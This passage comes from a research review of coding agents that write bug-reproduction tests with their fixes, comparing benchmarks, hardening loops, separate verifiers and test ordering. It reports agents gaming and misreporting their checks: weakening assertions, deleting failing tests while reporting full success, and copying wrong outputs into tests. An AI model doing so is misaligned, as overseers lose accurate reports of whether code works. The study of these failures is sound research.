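4. If this share is above 0.2, the agent keeps its fix but goes back to its original test. If the share is 0.2 or less and the test has changed substantially, the loop ends.
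5. If the loop continues, the agent sees an altered fix that passed its test. The message explains that the test is too narrow, that the fix may have the same blind spot, and that the agent should strengthen both.

Suppose an agent starts with the test `!= 3` and the fix that divides with `//`. The agent leaves the test unchanged in the first round, so the loop continues. Then an altered version passes the test even though it returns 2 for `[1,2,3,4]` and still returns the upper middle entry for every other list of even length. Seeing this, the agent rereads the bug report and changes the test to `== 2.5`. Its own fix now fails, so it changes `//` to `/`.

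With GPT-5-mini on 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, CoHarden resolved 69.4%. The same agent resolved 61.4% when it wrote a fix and a test together without CoHarden's additions. Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Tasks resolved | Fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without the hardening loop | 61.0% | 82.6% |
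| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Five rounds of general advice to review and improve | 63.8% | 66.7% |

Without hardening, the agent wrote more fail-to-pass tests but fixed fewer bugs, so a developer who chose between the two versions by their SWT-bench scores would pick the one without hardening. A test that checks little is unlikely to contradict the gold fix, so it easily meets the fail-to-pass standard, but it also lets the agent stop too early. As hardening made the tests stricter over successive rounds, the share that were fail-to-pass fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, presumably because some of the added requirements were wrong.

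CoHarden also helped stronger models. With GPT-5.4, it resolved 76.2% of the tasks, compared with 70.0% for the simpler agent. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78.7% and 70.8%. With GPT-5-mini, it cost $0.84 per bug instead of $0.56. Writing the altered fixes accounted for less than a tenth of the cost.

Most of the improvement came early. CoHarden had resolved 61.0% of the tasks after the first round, 67.8% after the second and 69.4% at the end. Only 106 of the 433 bugs reached a second round of altered fixes. The gains probably levelled off partly because the same agent writes both the fix and the test, so both can reflect the same misunderstanding. In the median example, the agent could have responded to the feedback by changing the test to `== 2`. That test is stricter than `!= 3` but still passes with the wrong fix, so the loop would have ended.

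Another weakness of the stopping rule is that it checks only that the test hasn't become weaker, so the loop may end with a test nearly as lax as before. If the agent changes `!= 3` to "not 3 and not 17", most wrong fixes still pass. Because they also passed the previous test, they don't raise the share in step 3.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the stricter tests, because the feedback also includes a checklist for the fix. The checklist items are to look for the root cause, search for other places with the same bug, and compare the new output with the report. The general advice in the last row of the table had no such checklist, so an agent might benefit from the checklist alone.

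### Tests that cover only one symptom

A test with a precise assertion can still accept a wrong fix if the bug affects places the test doesn't check. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) describes a bug in Django's administration pages. Chinese characters in a certain kind of data field appeared as codes such as `\u4e2d` in both the editing form and the read-only display, which use different code. e-Otter++ wrote a test that required the characters to appear in the form and the codes to be absent. The agent corrected the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, but the read-only page still showed the codes.

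Guo and colleagues found this case while testing whether better reproduction tests lead to better fixes. They ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and replaced the agent's own reproduction step with a test from one of three generators. The unmodified agent resolved 74 bugs. It resolved 71 with tests from e-Otter++, 71 with Issue2Test and 73 with AssertFlip.

Even the fail-to-pass tests barely helped. On the bugs where a generator had produced one, the change was −1 bug out of 50 for e-Otter++, 0 out of 42 for Issue2Test and +2 out of 70 for AssertFlip. These differences could be due to chance, and the sample is small enough that a gain of a few points, like the one in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, could easily go undetected. GPT-5.4 is also a stronger model than GPT-5-mini and may need less help to reproduce a bug.

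The SWE-Doctor system first lists the separate requirements in the bug report and writes a test for each. It revises each test until the test fails for the reason given in the requirement, and discards tests that fail before reaching the relevant code. For the Django bug, this should produce one test for the form and another for the read-only page, if the model identifies both requirements in the report.

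SWE-Doctor uses these tests to diagnose the bug, rather than only asking the agent to make them pass. A second agent runs each test in a debugger, inspects the program's values, and records where the fault seems to be and how it leads to the failure. The fixing agent receives these records, the list of requirements, and a prompt instruction to check every requirement before submitting.

Across five models, SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 75.7% of 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On 107 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the figures were 59.4% and 50.5%. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison five times on 50 of these harder bugs with GPT-5.4-mini. The averages were 54.0% and 42.4%, so SWE-Doctor's overall advantage on them is probably not due to chance.

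It is less certain how much of the gain comes from having several tests. In a single run on 50 of the harder bugs, SWE-Doctor resolved 56%. It resolved 46% to 48% when it had a single test from one of the three generators, and 48% with its own tests but no debugging. Guo and colleagues conclude that multiple tests help mainly on bugs where the generated tests are fail-to-pass. They have very little evidence for this, because their percentages imply only 15 such bugs, of which mini-SWE-agent resolved 8 and SWE-Doctor resolved 9, with or without debugging.

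### Benchmarks that include wrong fixes

A benchmark can measure strictness directly by running the agent's tests on wrong fixes as well as the gold fix. In *OmniCode*, most of the wrong fixes come from real repair attempts. Its developers ran Agentless with four small or older models and collected the patches that failed, aiming for three per bug. For Python bugs, they added a wrong patch that Gemini 2.5 Flash made by altering the correct one. A submission succeeds only if its tests pass on the gold fix and fail on every wrong patch.

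The scores are much lower than on SWT-bench. The best result in any language was 25.0%, from SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. The best Python result was 18.7%, also with DeepSeek-V3.1. The next table shows how some of the scores would change if the tests only had to pass on the gold fix:

| Model and language | Gold fix only | Gold fix and all wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, C++ | 43.8% | 25.0% |
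| DeepSeek-V3.1, Java | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, C++ | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, Java | 7.8% | 1.3% |

The "gold fix only" column is an easier standard than fail-to-pass, because a test that also passes on the buggy version would qualify. The gap between the columns therefore includes tests that never detected the bug as well as tests that detected it but accept wrong fixes. Some wrong patches may also repair the reported bug but break something else. A good reproduction test would pass on such a patch, and *OmniCode* would count the test as a failure.

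Sun and colleagues deliberately made their wrong fixes hard to detect. Their benchmark has 800 tasks in ten languages and 2,636 wrong fixes, called mutants. Claude Sonnet 4 created the mutants by adding mistakes from a list of common ones to the gold fixes, such as an off-by-one limit or a missing check for empty input. Each mutant had to fail at least one of the developers' fail-to-pass tests. A model then wrote ten sets of tests for each task, and the researchers chose from the mutants that passed more than three of the sets.

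This selection strongly affects the results. Tests from DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 72.9% of mutants made by simple mechanical rules, but only 36.2% of the selected ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 75.4% and 63.7%. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers made the mutants, and the rates here are low partly because the researchers chose to keep the difficult ones.

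The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 71.7% of the selected mutants in the Python tasks, but it produced tests that failed on the buggy version and passed on the gold fix for only 40.4% of those tasks. The detection rate can be higher because a mutant counts as detected even if the tests also fail on the gold fix. Tests that wrongly fail on every version would detect every mutant, so the detection rate probably overstates how well these tests distinguish correct fixes from wrong ones.

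*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by discarding every test that fails on the correct program before counting mutants. It also uses newer models. Its task differs from fixing a bug because the agent gets a detailed written specification of a command-line application, without the code, and has to write a complete set of tests. The benchmark covers 165 applications, with an average of 74 mutants each. Each mutant violates one requirement. A typical application has several hundred reference tests, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one of them.

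| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants detected | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

The last column comes from a separate task, in which the models wrote the application from the same specification. They understood the specification well enough to write mostly correct programs and mostly correct tests, but the tests missed about half of the mutants or more. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol try out the correct program raised its share of valid tests to 98.4%, but the share of mutants detected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about how the program should behave was not the main problem. Combining the tests of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't help much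 either, and still missed 41% of the mutants.

These percentages do not transfer directly to bug fixing, where a report tells the agent which behaviour to check and the test can be much narrower. But the causes are similar to those in the SymPy and Django cases. One application, ast-grep, searches code for patterns and should accept several files at once, but a mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the mistake, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file and missed it. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong shell, Zsh instead of Elvish. Claude Opus 5 requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the right commands, so the Zsh script passed.

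## Tests that repeat the agent's own implementation

Test 3 for the median bug, `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2`, checks for the same wrong value that the agent's fix returns. An agent can end up with such a test in several ways, and running the test on the old code reveals only some of them.

### Four routes to a circular test

The agent may *copy the output*. It runs its new function, sees 2 and writes 2 into the assertion.

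The agent may also misread the bug report and repeat the mistake in both the fix and the test. Suppose it assumes that a median has to be a whole number. It then divides with `//` in the fix and writes a test that expects 2. It didn't copy the 2 from the fix, and it would expect the same value even if it wrote the test first.

An agent that starts with the correct test, `== 2.5`, can still edit the failing assertion instead of the code. It might change the expected value to 2, weaken the comparison, or delete the test.

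A test may also *check internal details* that another correct fix would lack. For example, a test of the agent's helper function `average_middle` fails on the gold fix, which correctly returns 2.5 but has no such function. A test can fail on the gold fix in this way even when the agent's fix is correct.

| Route | Example | Result on the buggy version | Does this expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
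| Copied output | `== 2`, the value the agent saw | fail | no |
| Copied output | "is an integer", the type the agent saw | pass | yes |
| Misread report | `== 2`, worked out from the misreading | fail | no |
| Edited assertion | `== 2.5` changed to `== 2` | fail | no |
| Edited assertion | `== 2.5` changed to "is not None" | pass | yes |
| Deleted test | none left | nothing to run | no |
| Internal detail | a call to `average_middle` | import error | partly |

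Running tests on the buggy version exposes those that check behaviour the agent's edit didn't change, but it can't show whether the new behaviour is right. The import error in the last row is a warning that the test depends on a name from the agent's own fix, but a good test for a function requested in the bug report would stop with the same error. A test that requires the exact wording of a new error message gives no such warning.

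*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a study of developers' working habits, quotes the advice that a test "should fail if you revert the implementation". Test 3 meets that standard, and so did all the candidate-specific checks that Xu and Wu found.

### Fixes and tests that are wrong together

If an agent's tests had nothing to do with the mistakes in its fixes, the two would be wrong together only by chance. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* checked this with OpenHands and GPT-5-mini, which wrote a fix and a test for each bug in the same run. The agent resolved 61.7% of the tasks and wrote a fail-to-pass test for 72.3%. The fix was therefore wrong in 38.3% of tasks and the test in 27.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in

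0.383 × 0.277 = 0.106, or 10.6% of tasks.

The observed share was 19.9%, nearly twice as high. The percentages correspond to these counts out of 433 tasks:

| | Fail-to-pass test | Any other test |
|---|---|---|
| Task resolved | 233 | 34 |
| Task not resolved | 80 | 86 |

If errors in the test and the fix were independent, the lower right cell would contain about 46 tasks instead of 86. The test was wrong for 52% of the wrong fixes but only 13% of the correct ones, so the agent's tests were less reliable when there was a mistake to catch. In the 80 tasks in the lower left cell, the test was valid but too lax to reject the agent's wrong fix.

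*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* concludes that the fix and the test probably share a misinterpretation. A vague report or a difficult bug could also make both wrong, even if separate systems wrote them. The paper's experiment with four separate test generators allows a rough comparison. When one run produced both the fix and the test, the agent failed to fix 71.7% of the bugs for which its test was not fail-to-pass and 25.6% of the others. When the tests came from the separate generators and the agent worked without them, the rates were 55.5% and 31.6%.

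By the same calculation, joint failures were about 1.4 times as common as chance predicts for the separate systems, and 1.9 times for the single run. The separate generators used various models, so these ratios aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that hard bugs explain part of the 19.9% and that sharing a run adds to it.

### How faulty code affects the tests written for it

An experiment can separate these causes by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the model sees faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, did this with five models and three collections of short Python tasks:

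1. Each model wrote ten solutions per task from the task description.
2. The researchers kept solutions that returned a wrong result on at least one of the benchmark's tests. They dropped those that crashed or failed more than half of the tests, and chose the hardest remaining one to detect for each task.
3. The model wrote tests from the description alone, from the description and the faulty code, or from the faulty code alone, each time in a new conversation.
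4. In a further condition, the model wrote the tests in a conversation that already contained the request for the code and the faulty solution as its own answer.
5. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct reference code.

Tests that the model wrote from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the conversation that contained the faulty solution. The table shows the change from the description-only rate in percentage points.

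| Model | Description and faulty code, new conversation | Same conversation as the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.1 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −15.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.2 | −17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −12.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −10.7 | −7.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Tests based on both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults on average than tests based on the code alone. Even with prompts to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests, the model detected roughly 13 to 16 points fewer faults than with the description alone.

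The tests missed the faults despite having suitable inputs. In nearly every condition they ran more than 90% of the lines, and the description-only tests often triggered the fault less frequently than the others. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the difference probably lies in the assertions, although they did not examine these directly. In the median example, a model shown the `//` version may well call `median([1,2,3,4])` but expect 2.

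The models also couldn't run the code and copy its output, because the only feedback they got was about tests that did not compile. They must have taken the wrong values from reading the code or from their own misunderstanding. An agent that can run its code can also copy wrong values from the output.

The experiment used only faulty solutions, so it doesn't measure how often the code is wrong. But agents usually write tests when the code already exists. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 agent patches with tests and found that the agent had written at least one of the surviving tests before its last necessary code edit in only 16.7% of them.

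An earlier study also included correct code, which shows whether it is the code or the mistake in it that does the harm. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, five kinds of prompt for 470 short tasks. These are the averages over their three benchmarks:

| What the model received | Tests that pass on correct code | Faulty programs that a correct test detects |
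|---|---|---|
| Description | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

The last column gives detection rates for the same faulty programs that appeared in the prompts. Correct code in the prompt helped the models detect these programs, while faulty code made the tests much less accurate. Detection fell less than accuracy because a model wrote several tests per task, and one good test is enough to detect a fault. Detection rates are far higher than in the newer study, which chose faults that are hard to detect.

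In the newer study, adding the description to the faulty code made almost no difference, but Huang and colleagues found that it raised detection from 42.1% to 63.3%. They also found that models are misled less by their own code. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered test accuracy by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. This difference is not very reliable, because results vary a great deal between models and the faulty code seemed to help in several cases.

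Huang and colleagues' evidence from real projects is weaker. They tried nearly 1,000 bugs but kept only 41, because the models produced no correct test for most of the rest. On those 41, the average detection rate was 13.5% with the corrected code and 7.1% with the buggy code, counting only cases where every test for the task was correct. Two of the 11 models account for about four fifths of that gap. When a single correct test was enough, the rates were 35.3% and 31.0%.

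### Why a wrong patch did no harm on SWT-bench

An older result seems to contradict both studies. Mündler and colleagues gave GPT-4 a bug report and a patch, and asked it in a single request to write tests. On 172 tasks for which GPT-4 had also produced a wrong patch that could be applied to the code, the success rate was the same with the gold patch and the wrong one.

| Patch in the prompt | Success rate | At least one test fails on the buggy version | Change coverage |
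|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | 10.5% | 64.0% | 18.4% |
| Wrong patch | 10.5% | 50.0% | 13.2% |
| None | 8.1% | 52.3% | 12.5% |

The different definitions of success explain much of this. SWT-bench never runs a test on the wrong patch from the prompt. Suppose that patch is the `//` version of `median`, and the model writes `median([1,3]) == 2`. The test succeeds on SWT-bench because the buggy version returns 3 and the gold fix returns 2. Konstantinou and colleagues would count it as a failure because the `//` version also returns 2, so the test does not detect the mistake. A wrong patch in the prompt can therefore lead the model to write a test that misses the patch's fault, without lowering the SWT-bench score.

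A wrong patch could still lower the score by leading the model to expect a wrong value, as in `== 2`. The experiment is too small to rule this out. A rate of 10.5% is only 18 successes out of 172, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of several points. GPT-4 also failed at most of these tasks for other reasons, which left few good tests for a wrong patch to spoil.

The prompts also differed in which files they included. When Mündler and colleagues supplied a patch, they included the files it changed, and when they didn't, they included files found by a text search. Even a wrong patch may therefore have pointed GPT-4 to the right part of the project. The model also had a bug report, which often includes the wrong result and sometimes the right one. The experiment shows that a model given a wrong patch can still reproduce a reported symptom, but it doesn't show that the resulting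 tests would catch the mistake in that patch.

### Checks that demand more than the specification

A test can also follow the code too closely when the code is correct. A test that requires something the specification leaves open will reject other correct implementations. Most benchmarks can't detect this, because they have only one correct implementation to run the test on.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent's checks on several implementations. Each of its 291 tasks contains one requirement from the description of a feature in a real Python project. The agent receives the requirement, the project and a reference implementation. It is told to treat the requirement as the standard, but not whether the reference implementation meets it. The agent then writes checks and a set of inputs to run them on.

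Zhong and colleagues call an agent's checks for a requirement *faithful* if they reject a version in which a model has deliberately broken the requirement, and accept both the gold implementation and at least one alternative that differs only in code the requirement does not govern. With the gold implementation as the reference, the four agents they tested wrote faithful checks for 45% to 63% of the tasks. Their checks wrongly rejected a valid implementation on 15% to 27% of the tasks.

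The alternatives used to measure this false alarm rate each break a neighbouring requirement of the same feature. A check that rejects one goes beyond its own requirement, but a developer might still want to know about the other fault. When the agent saw the gold implementation, its checks rejected the gold implementation itself much less often.

On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues replaced the gold reference with the version that breaks the requirement. In the table, each arrow points from the result with the gold reference to the result with the broken one.

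| Agent | Checks reject the broken version | Checks reject the gold version | Faithful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Every agent's checks became less faithful, by 19 to 31 points. The requirement was the same in both conditions, so faithful checks should not have changed. Seeing the broken version did not help any of the agents reject it.

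The agents responded differently when their checks rejected the reference. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always assumed that the checks were wrong, and their final checks often accepted the broken code, much like an agent that changes `== 2.5` to `== 2`. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly assumed that the implementation was wrong. Their checks still detected the broken version, but rejected the gold version more often because they included conditions that weren't in the requirement.

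Better inputs would solve only part of the problem. Where possible, Zhong and colleagues reran the checks that had missed a violation, using inputs known to reveal it. Checks by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed the violation about three quarters of the time, compared with half for GLM-5.3 and a third for GPT-5.6-sol. As in the experiments with short programs, the fault was often in the behaviour the check expected, rather than in its input.

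### Weakened assertions and deleted tests

In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) documents agents editing tests until they pass. The system in this case study operates the web pages of a large business application, decides what to test, and writes the tests. When a test fails, another agent revises it and runs it again, up to 16 times. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days of operation.

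In one case, a test used `expect(value).toBe(5)` to require a value of exactly 5. During the fourth round of repairs, the agent changed this to `expect(value).toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any number except zero, and the test passed. In another case, the agent repeatedly failed to repair a test of page navigation, then removed it. The system reported the work as completed, with 100% of the remaining tests passing.

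The same change to the median test would turn `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` into a check that the result is not zero. Running the weakened test on the buggy version would expose the problem, because the buggy version returns 3 and the test would pass. If the agent deleted the test instead, running the remaining tests would not reveal it, so a scaffold would have to compare the list of tests before and after the repair.

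Lee shows that both kinds of edit occur but does not report how often. The system's task was also to repair tests, not the application, so editing a test was the obvious response to a failure, whereas an agent fixing a bug can also change the code. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion or to the set of tests, because the agent has no reliable record of what each test was meant to check.

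Banning agents from editing tests would go too far, because the test itself may be wrong. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote missing functions for existing projects and could revise both its code and its tests for up to ten rounds. Over the rounds, its tests passed on the correct implementation more often and detected more mutants. So revision can remove wrong expectations without making the tests weaker overall, at least when the model is also prompted to strengthen tests that already pass.

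### A separate test writer

If the code in the conversation misleads the model, a natural remedy is to have somebody else write the tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that an agent's own tests should never count as evidence for releasing its software. In their proposal, a separate *verifier* first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code. It then reads the code and adds more tests. The agent that wrote the code, the *builder*, receives the failing inputs and the requirement they violate, but not the tests, so it can't tailor its code to them.

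Even in a new conversation, without the builder's code and reasoning, a second copy of the same model has the same training and may misread a specification in the same way. Sion and April acknowledge this objection and point out that separate human teams are not fully independent either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that different people had written independently still tended to fail on the same inputs.

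Some developers prefer the opposite arrangement, requesting tests in the same conversation as the code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* quotes one who recommends this because the model then almost always finds problems. This is personal experience rather than a measurement, but it may be compatible with the experiments, because writing tests makes the model go through its code again, which can reveal a mistake even if the finished tests are weak.

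Sion and April tested their proposal on three small Python services, including one for documents and payments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its tests, and verifiers then wrote more tests. The researchers ran all the tests on versions with 46 deliberately inserted faults and repeated the experiment five times.

| Who wrote the tests | Access to the builder's code | Inserted faults detected |
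|---|---|---|
| Builder (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | yes | 85.1% |
| Same model, new conversation | no | 90.6% |
| Same model, new conversation | yes | 93.7% |
| Same model, new conversation | after a first set of tests | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | after a first set of tests | 85.1% |

Of the 46 faults, the verifier with delayed access detected 11 more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. The faults that the builder's tests missed typically concerned details that the builder had implemented correctly but not tested. For instance, the builder's tests never checked that a payment service recognises a repeated request from the same user even after a new login.

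An error in the researchers' program stopped 282 of the verifiers' tests from running properly. When the researchers ran these tests later, the advantage of the new conversation grew slightly.

The new conversation may account for only part of the improvement. Unlike the builder, a verifier that could read the code also received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder, but it was the only model from another company, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability.

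More importantly, it could not test the objection about shared misreadings, because the builder's code was correct in all 15 runs. That may also be why access to the code did no harm here. Correct code also improved the tests in Huang and colleagues' study.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tests the objection more directly. Models repaired code after a software library's interface changed, and a set of tests determined whether each repair was released. Every model wrote tests from the same prompt, so one model's tests could also be used to check another model's repairs. The average rate of wrong releases was 0.161 with tests from the same model and 0.187 with tests from a different one. If models were especially likely to miss their own mistakes, the rate should have been higher with tests from the same model.

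The test writer's ability seemed to matter more. Tests from the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24.0% of wrong repairs, while those from a separate test writer let through 7.0%. On tasks that Qwen3-8B had got wrong, its tests let through about 10 of its 76 wrong repairs, compared with 2 for the separate writer. This gap could arise because Qwen3-8B misread the task the same way in its repair and its tests, or because it is a weaker test writer.

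Cuadron and Gupta report some contrary evidence. They asked four models to write test sets from the specification alone, then ran each set on correct human-written code and on incorrect code that the same model had written for the same request. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Test sets that pass on the correct code | Test sets that fail on the model's wrong code | Projects with wrong code |
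|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1–29%) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (43–93%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23–78%) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67–98%) | 20 |

Claude Fable 5's tests accepted 87% of its own wrong programs but only 56% of the correct programs written by humans. This would happen if the model misread the problem the same way in its programs and its tests. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.6, almost absent for Kimi K3, and reversed for GLM-5.2. With so few projects, these differences between models may be due to chance.

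The column for correct code shows a drawback of using separate test writers. Between 44% and 70% of the test sets did not pass on a correct program. Sion and April found that only about 1% to 2% of individual tests were wrong, but their services were small and precisely specified, and a single wrong test makes a whole set fail. A team that blocks every change that fails a separate writer's tests would therefore need someone to decide each time whether the code or the test is wrong.

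## Writing the test before or after the fix

In test-driven development, an agent writes its test before changing the code, so it has no fix of its own to copy from. This precaution takes fewer resources than using a separate test writer, because one agent does both jobs in the same run. The agent can still misread the bug report, and the test helps later developers only if the agent includes it in the submitted patch.

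### Five instructions for 120 bugs at Google

In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) directly compared writing the test before the fix with writing it after. They work on Passerine, an agent that repairs bugs in Google's internal code. The developers who review Passerine's patches had said they strongly prefer a fix that comes with a fail-to-pass test.

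The researchers collected 120 human-reported bugs from Google's issue tracker between May and September 2025: 36 in C++, 34 in Java, 17 each in Go and Python, 14 in Kotlin and 2 in Dart. For each bug, they had the developers' accepted fix and a fail-to-pass test, and the agent saw neither. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had at most 25 steps to search, view and edit files and run tests. It attempted each bug 20 times under each of five instructions:

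- *Fix only*: write a fix.
- *Test only*: write a reproduction test.
- *Free order*: write both, in any order.
- *Test first*: write a reproduction test and run it to confirm that it reproduces the bug. Then write the fix and refine it until the test passes.
- *Test last*: write the fix, then a new reproduction test, and refine the fix until the test passes.

The last two instructions differ in more than order, because only the test-first agent had to confirm that its test failed on the old code. All five instructions required the agent to analyse the root cause and write a plan before editing any file, so even a test-first agent had a theory of the bug, and perhaps a fix in mind, when it wrote its test.

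The agent mostly followed the order it was given. Among runs that edited any file, it edited a test file first in 79% of test-first runs and 4% of test-last runs. In free-order runs, where it could choose the order, it did so in 25%, so it usually started with the fix. It often wrote no test at all. It edited a test file in 56% of test-first runs, 54% of test-last runs and 44% of free-order runs, compared with 26% of fix-only runs.

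Asking for a test as well as a fix did not reduce the number of bugs that the agent fixed at least once in 20 runs. A fix counted as correct if it passed the developers' test. The free-order runs fixed 8 bugs that the fix-only runs did not, and missed 4 that the fix-only runs fixed. For 11 of these 12 bugs, only one of the 20 runs succeeded, so the difference may well be due to chance. The free-order and test-only runs each produced fail-to-pass tests for 8 bugs that the other missed.

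The order made almost no difference to whether the fix was correct. The fix was correct in 17% of test-first runs and in 18% of runs under each of the other two instructions that asked for both a fix and a test. Letting the agent choose the order produced a correct fix and a fail-to-pass test in the same patch for the most bugs. Writing a test took extra steps, mostly to run it and repair its errors, but an agent that wrote both a fix and a test used about as many tokens as one that wrote only a test.

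### Tests that work on the agent's fix or the developers' fix

Cheng and colleagues grade the tests in two ways. A *candidate* test fails on the buggy version and passes on the agent's own fix, so the agent can check whether a test qualifies. A *plausible* test is an ordinary fail-to-pass test, which must pass on the developers' fix instead. For the median bug, if the agent's fix divides with `//`, `== 2` is only a candidate test, `== 2.5` is only a plausible test, and `!= 3` is both.

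The table covers runs that the agent ended by itself, before reaching the step limit.

| If the run produced… | …how often it also produced | Free order | Test first | Test last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a candidate test | a plausible test | 45% | 53% | 44% |
| a candidate test | a right fix | 45% | 53% | 45% |
| a right fix | a plausible test | 39% | 33% | 54% |
| a plausible test | a right fix | 86% | 89% | 87% |

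The first row matters most to a developer who has no accepted fix to compare with. Tests that worked on the agent's own fix also worked on the developers' fix 53% of the time when the agent wrote the test first, and 44% when it wrote the test last. When the agent could choose the order, the figure was 45%, as expected given that it usually starts with the fix. Writing the test first made a passing test somewhat more trustworthy, but nearly half of such tests still failed to work on the developers' fix. The size of the 9-point gap is uncertain because the researchers give no confidence intervals and 20 runs on the same bug are not independent.

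In the third row, writing the test last does better. This order works well after a correct fix and badly after a wrong one. Suppose the agent runs its fixed function and copies the result into a test. The test will contain `== 2.5`, which is right, if the fix divides with `/`, but `== 2` if it divides with `//`. An agent that writes the test first has to work out 2.5 from the bug report in either case. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, correct code in the prompt similarly improved the tests, and faulty code made them worse.

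Missing tests probably contribute too, because a correct fix without a test counts as a failure in this row. Free-order agents also tended to write the fix first, but they reached only 39% and edited test files less often than test-last agents.

### Tests that the agent deletes

To find out why runs failed, Cheng and colleagues looked at free-order runs in which the agent had edited the right files but the fix or the test was inadequate. They grouped these runs by outcome and inspected a random 10% of each of the five largest groups, 63 runs in total.

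The most common failure was a patch with no test. Usually the agent had written a test and removed it before submitting. In 77% of these removals, the agent had treated the test as a temporary check on the fix, and in the other 23% it couldn't fix errors in the test. Some agents never wrote a test because they assumed that an existing test would reproduce the bug or that running the existing tests was enough. The percentages are rough because there were so few runs.

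Agents are often supposed to delete their temporary tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) prompted the agent to review its patch and then delete all its scratch scripts. They also treat fewer edits to test files as better discipline, whereas Google's reviewers would want a fix to include test changes. Their additional training cut the share of runs that edited test files from 30% to 18% on SWE-bench Verified.

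Cheng and colleagues suggest better instructions as an easy remedy. Their prompt told the agent to write a test and find the most relevant test file for it, but did not explicitly say to keep the test in the patch. Adding that instruction might help, but they did not try it.

Agents don't follow all such instructions. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined agents' commits in 268 projects that keep written instructions for agents in files such as AGENTS.md. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Sparse data exaggerate this split, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and so could only have a compliance rate of 0% or 100%.

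An instruction to keep the test is easy to enforce because a program can check whether the patch contains a test. But the finished patch does not show whether the agent wrote the test before the fix.

### How a fix and a test come to fit each other

In another group of failures, the fix and the test were consistent with each other but not with the developers' fix. This can happen whether the agent writes the test or the fix first. An agent might start with the test `median([1,3]) == 2`, which is a valid reproduction test because the old code returns 3. A fix that uses `//` passes it, so the agent stops. Or the agent might write the `//` fix first and then base a test on it, such as `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2`. In both cases, the passing result discourages the agent from checking its work further.

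Cheng and colleagues also describe agents that got stuck debugging and ran out of steps. Some were prone to revising a test until it passed on a broken fix, or to abandoning a correct fix after an unrelated or flaky test failed.

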